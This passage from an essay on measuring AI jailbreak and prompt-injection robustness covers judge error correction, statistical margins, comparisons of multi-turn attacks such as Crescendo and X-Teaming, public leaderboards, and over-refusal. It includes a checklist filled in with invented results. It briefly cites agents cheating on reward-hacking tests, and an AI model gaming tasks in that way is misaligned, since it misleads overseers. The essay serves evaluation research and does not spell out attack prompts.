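For the two systems in their example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, both of which are 0.5. The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, the formula divides by 0.10, so a two-percentage-point error in the ASR becomes a 20-point error in the estimate.

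Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This removes false positives but doesn't account for missed successes. One of Gao's small judges had a precision of 94% but detected only 17% of the harmful responses, so its corrected ASR would be far too low. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 has a precision of 90% when half of the attacks work, but only 32% when one in twenty works. Precision measured on a weak target therefore can't be used to correct the ASR for a strong one.

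The tester needs the judge's error rates for each target and each type of attack, which may be hard to get for a strong target. Timm and colleagues' sample included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and people found no successful jailbreaks among them. That is good evidence of a low false positive rate, but it doesn't show whether the judge would detect a real success on either model. A tester could use harmful responses from weaker models instead, though the stronger model might phrase harmful responses differently.

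Error rates can also differ by subject. Timm and colleagues' judge missed 11% of the successes in cybersecurity and 33% in biology. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the goals in a domain. With a third of successes missed, a jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. Their random search found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it found some for both models in all four other domains. Those models may be safer in biology, but the judge's errors could also partly explain the result. The threshold is still reachable, since jailbreaks written by an expert passed it ten times on the older Grok 4.3.

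## Comparing results and reporting them

If one jailbreak has an attack success rate (ASR) of 65% and another has 40%, the first succeeded more often in the tests. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this observation from the claim that the first jailbreak is better, which also covers attacks nobody ran and depends on what "better" means.

### Comparing models

The simplest sound comparison is between two models given the same test. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 commercial models and also attacked each model over several turns. Single prompts succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% on GPT-5.4.

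To see which of these differences could be chance, Conley and Chang use the standard 95% margin of error,

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of trials. For single prompts the margin is about 0.7 percentage points on each model, so the two are effectively tied.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful for the multi-turn attacks. The 6,986 attacks took place in only 1,456 conversations, or roughly 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. GPT-5.4's margin of error is about four points if *n* is the number of attacks and nine if it is the number of conversations. Attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true margin is likely between the two. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.4 in the multi-turn test whichever *n* is used.

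A tester can also compare one model before and after a change. When Conley and Chang turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast and changed nothing else in the evaluation, its multi-turn ASR fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. The reasoning setting is the obvious explanation. If a developer had instead trained the model on similar attacks, the same drop would be weaker evidence of how it handles new attacks, so the test should include attacks developed against the updated version.

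Small changes between versions are easy to misread. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if the ASR rises by more than three points on any of the most successful types of single prompt. They chose three points because the largest margin of error on any model's overall single-prompt rate was 2.11 points. But each type contains only some of the 2,006 prompts, so its margin is larger. With 100 prompts and an ASR of 30%, the margin is about nine points, so this rule could hold back many releases unnecessarily.

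The same report's comparison of each model's single-prompt and multi-turn rates is less convincing, because the two tests used different tactics and grouped their requests into different categories. The report describes GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% as a ninefold increase under multi-turn pressure, but these differences mean the increase can't measure the effect of conversation. Amazon's Nova Lite had a multi-turn rate 34.74 points below its single-prompt rate. It is more likely that the single prompts happened to target its weaknesses than that conversation made it so much safer.

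Evaluations that share a benchmark name may run different tests, so a model could have three very different HarmBench scores that are all correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists results for 81 models that received 400 harmful requests directly, with no attack. The original HarmBench evaluation applied 16 attack methods to its requests and used a different judge. *MT-JailBench* took 159 requests from the same collection and tested each one over several turns.

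### The strongest attack on GPT-4o

Two attacks are comparable if they have the same goals, equal budgets and a judge that people have checked. *MT-JailBench* has no human labels, so its judging was equal but not validated. Combining its smaller budget with the requirement that three judges agree changed the ranking on GPT-4o again:

| | As originally run | Equal budgets | Three judges | Both controls |
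|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain of Attack** | 92.5% (1st) | 80.5% (1st) | 49.1% (3rd) | 44.7% (3rd) |
| **X-Teaming** | 87.9% (2nd) | 71.7% (4th) | 72.6% (1st) | 59.8% (2nd) |
| **Foot-in-the-Door** | 86.8% (3rd) | 79.3% (joint 2nd) | 17.6% (5th) | 17.6% (5th) |
| **Crescendo** | 74.2% (4th) | 79.3% (joint 2nd) | 64.8% (2nd) | 67.3% (1st) |
| **ActorBreaker** | 64.8% (5th) | 30.8% (5th) | 43.4% (4th) | 19.5% (4th) |

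Crescendo went from fourth to first even though its success rate fell, because the other attacks' rates fell more. Neither control alone was enough to put it first. With only the budgets equalized, Chain of Attack still led by two goals out of 159, and with three judges and the original budgets, X-Teaming led. Chain of Attack's fall came mostly from the change in judging, which lowered its success rate by 43.4 points with its budget unchanged.

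Crescendo's final lead over X-Teaming is 7.5 points, or 12 goals, and it might be chance. Because both attacks had the same goals, the best way to check is to count the goals on which only one of them succeeded. If Crescendo alone succeeded on *b* goals and X-Teaming alone on *c*, out of *n* in total, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

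If *b* is 16 and *c* is 4, the 95% margin is 5.4 points and Crescendo's lead is probably real. If *b* is 30 and *c* is 18, the lead is still 12 goals but the margin is 8.5 points, so it could easily be luck. The success rates alone can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to publish the result for every goal. Crescendo also led on both Llama models, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but X-Teaming led on GPT-5 by 25.2% to 18.3%. Crescendo's 36-goal lead over Chain of Attack on GPT-4o is too large to be chance.

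Crescendo's lead, if it is real, holds only for a small budget. With the original budgets and all three judges, X-Teaming led by 7.8 points. Crescendo is probably the better choice for someone with little time, and X-Teaming for someone with more. The smaller budget also ruled out X-Teaming's restarts, so equal limits can still favour one design.

### Hijacking rates and jailbreak rates

Suppose an email assistant obeys 5% of the malicious instructions that strangers send it, and a multi-turn attacker gets it to write forbidden content for 20% of harmful goals. The first figure is a share of emails and the second is a share of goals, each with its own attack budget, so their ratio doesn't show that the assistant is four times as vulnerable to jailbreaks as to hijacking. Allowing twice as many turns could raise the second figure to 30% even if the assistant stayed the same.

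The developer could try to convert both rates into expected harm. If the assistant receives 1,000 malicious emails a month and ten people try to jailbreak it in that time, with one goal each, the developer should expect about 50 hijacks and two jailbreaks. Hijacking might be the more urgent problem despite its lower rate, unless one jailbreak does far more damage than one hijack. This is the right way to set priorities, but developers rarely know how often attackers will try or how much harm they will do.

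A more practical option is a profile, which gives each family of attack its own line and its own unit. Readers can then compare two models one line at a time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, gives these results for two models released in November 2026:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemical misuse: chance of a break within one attempt** | 1.4% | 5.7% |
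| **Biological misuse: chance of a break within one attempt** | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| **Reward hacking: share of runs in which the agent cheated** | 0.8% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did better on all three, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much chemical misuse matters relative to cheating. But these are only some of the tracker's results, and the order could reverse on others. The reader would then have to decide which results matter for the product. A company building an email assistant would probably look at indirect injection first.

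Profiles are also useful within a single family. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the Chinese open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under one attack technique. A single ASR for the model would be almost meaningless, because it would mostly reflect how often the tester used that technique. If the technique worked 99.4% of the time, the average would be about 10% if a tenth of the prompts used it and about 50% if half did.

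A report can also show how success grows with the attacker's budget, or fix a level of success and give the cost of reaching it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, takes the second approach by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for one that worked across every domain on Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

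A cost is easier to interpret than a percentage because you can compare it with what a plausible attacker could afford. But these figures assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expert help increased the number of such jailbreaks about tenfold. Costs also wouldn't put hijacking and jailbreaks on one scale, since getting help with a weapon and stealing one user's bank statement are very different threats even if each costs $58.

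### Reading public results

In July 2026, Constantin reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. According to the headline, attack success rates reached 88%.

The 88% seems to come from *Proprietary Problems*, which Cisco had published in May. There it is the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off, and it covers every category of request, including murder, illegal logging and branded content. It is very unlikely to be a bioweapons rate for one model. Most categories had only five attacks per model, so a model's rate in one of them could be 80% or 100% but not 88%. Across all 15 models, the highest rate in any category with at least 50 attacks was 61.33%, for murder.

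The models behind the three chatbots in the story also had lower rates than Grok. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 73.35%, but no GPT model's rate was above 24.68% and no Claude model's was above 16.20%. Conley and Chang tested the models without the finished products' system prompts and filters, so these rates don't show how often an attack on ChatGPT itself would work. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation pipeline and did not recheck them.

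Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the findings are meant to inform AI Defense, a Cisco product, and that Conley and Chang want companies to add protections outside the model. That may well be good advice, but Cisco sells such protections.

Gray Swan's tracker keeps indirect prompt injection in a separate benchmark from chemical and biological misuse, so it avoids mixing hijacking with jailbreaks. But each misuse benchmark combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks. If half the attacks are of each kind, an overall rate of 5% could mean 5% on both, or 1% on single prompts and 9% on conversations. A developer worried about long conversations would need the separate figures.

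The meaning of "attempt" matters even more. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, an attempt is one message from a user. Suppose every attacker breaks one model on the second message of a conversation and another model on the tenth. The success rates per attempt would be 50% and 10%, although both models failed in every conversation. The per-message rate shows that the second model takes more work to break, but readers could mistake it for the share of attackers who succeed.

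In the competition that ended on 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% when each message counts as one attempt. Of those people, 1,179 (26%) had at least one break. Before comparing either rate with the misuse benchmarks, a reader should check whether those benchmarks also count each message as an attempt.

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the results more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. It also has customers among the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red-teaming and safety training for models. A similar ranking from an independent test would be reassuring, though neither fact is a reason to dismiss the tracker.

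### Composite scores and public rankings

A sixteen-line profile is awkward to use when choosing among dozens of models. A composite score combines the lines into one number, which makes it much easier to draw up a first shortlist.

Counting answers to harmless requests can prevent a simple way of gaming a safety test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a Safety Index on 1 December, explains that a model that refused everything would come first if the score counted only refusals of harmful requests. The index therefore combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight.

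Another advantage of public rankings is that they compare different developers' models on the same test. Developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a new model only with their previous one. A shared test shows whether a competitor has already solved a problem. If one company's model can be broken for $58 and another's withstands the same attacks, the first company can't easily argue that better protection is impossible. Rankings also draw attention to the weakest models, which an attacker who has failed elsewhere is likely to try next.

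The main difficulty with a composite score is choosing the weights. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 88% and answers 90%. If refusing harmful requests counts for 70% of the score, A gets 86.6 and B gets 88.6. If it counts for 90%, A gets 94.2 and B gets 88.2. The ranking depends on the weights, and reasonable people could choose either set, so anyone who publishes a composite score should also publish its parts and weights.

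A composite score can also seem broader than it is. The Safety Index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis lists malicious tool calls and extraction of a model's safety policy as future work, so a high score is not evidence that an agent would resist hijacking.

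The systems being ranked differ as well. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those include, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This fairly simulates a determined attacker, who can download an open model and run it without a filter. But a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filter would learn little from the gap between that model and a closed one.

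Old tests are another problem for rankings. Stanford AIMS Lab marks its version of HarmBench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the models well. Conley and Chang also cite a study by Ren and colleagues that found many safety benchmarks track general capability, so a higher score may just mean the model is more capable. I would be wary of any ranking in which the top ten models are within a few points of each other.

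### Refusals of harmless requests

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a treatment with a better survival rate may still not be better overall, because of its side effects. The most common side effect of making a model harder to attack is that it refuses harmless requests, and a report that gives only the ASR leaves this out.

XSTest is a well-known test of whether a model refuses harmless requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, its 450 prompts include harmless ones that sound dangerous and unsafe ones that resemble them. The lab marks the test as saturated, so a tester should probably write harmless requests to match the attack goals. For a multi-turn test, these would be conversations that cover the same subjects as the attacks and get more specific in the same way, but end with a request that the policy allows.

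In a hijacking test, the equivalent is a document with instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. For example, a user might ask the agent to read a colleague's email and carry out the requests in it.

### A reporting checklist

The margin of error used in the Cisco report is also unreliable when an attack rarely works. With no successes, it gives a margin of zero, as if the attack could never work. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, is more reliable here. For no successes in 200 independent tries, it runs from 0% to about 1.9%. If a test runs each goal several times, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole goals rather than individual runs, because runs of the same goal tend to have similar results.

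The table lists what a report should contain and fills it in for two tests with invented results. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Hijacking test | Multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | An update makes an email assistant harder to hijack. | A chatbot is easier to jailbreak when it can see the conversation history. |
| **Target** | The old and new versions, with exact version names, test dates, system prompt, tools and settings. Neither has an input filter. | One version of the chatbot, with its exact name, test dates, settings, and the system prompt and filters that customers get. |
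| **Attacker** | A stranger who controls the body of one email. Testers wrote half of the attacks against each version. | A named language model that reads each reply before writing the next message. It can't see the system prompt. |
| **Goals** | 200 pairs of a user's task and an injected action. The assistant would perform each action if the user asked. | 150 requests that clearly break the written policy, without near-duplicates. |
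| **Success** | The simulated mailbox shows that the injected action happened. | The replies give usable help with the original goal, either in one reply or spread over several. |
| **Attempt and budget** | One run per pair. The assistant always opens the malicious email. | Ten queries per run, including retries and discarded drafts. Three runs per goal in each condition. |
| **Baseline** | With no attack, the old version completes 94% of users' tasks and the new one 93%. Neither performs an injected action. | The plain request, sent ten times, and the same attacker using ten fresh chats. |
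| **Checks on scoring** | A person reads all 34 apparent successes and 50 random failures, and finds no errors. | People read every flagged run and 150 random rejected runs per condition. For conversations, 114 of 117 flagged runs are real successes, and 6 of the 150 rejected runs are missed ones. |
| **Result** | Old: 24 of 200, or 12% (8–17%). New: 10 of 200, or 5% (3–9%). | After correcting for judge errors: plain request 7% (3–11%), fresh chats 15% (10–20%), conversation 28% (21–35%). |
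| **Difference** | 18 attacks work only on the old version and 4 only on the new one. The ASR falls by 7 points (2.5–11.5). | The history adds 13 points (6–20). |
| **Other outcomes** | Under attack, the old version completes 81% of users' tasks and the new one 86%. | Separate results for each subject and for each number of queries up to ten. |
| **Harmless requests refused** | Of 100 emails with instructions that the user wants followed, the old version declines 3 and the new one 9. | Of 150 matching harmless conversations, the chatbot refuses the last request in 12, or 8% (5–13%). |
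| **Limits** | One email per run, and no attacker who adapts to the assistant's behaviour. | One attacker model and one language. A skilled person might do better. |

The report should also include the result for each goal, so others can calculate their own intervals and comparisons. Testers can leave out the working attacks, send them to the developer, and describe them publicly by type.

The developer can conclude from the first test that the update made the assistant harder to hijack with a single email. The second test supports the claim that this attacker, when limited to ten queries, does better if the chatbot can see the history. Neither result helps decide whether the assistant, at 5%, is safer than the chatbot, at 28%.

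The rise in refusals from 3 to 9 in the first test could be chance, since the test used only 100 emails, but the update may also have taught the assistant to ignore instructions that users want it to follow. The developer should test a few hundred more harmless emails before releasing the update.
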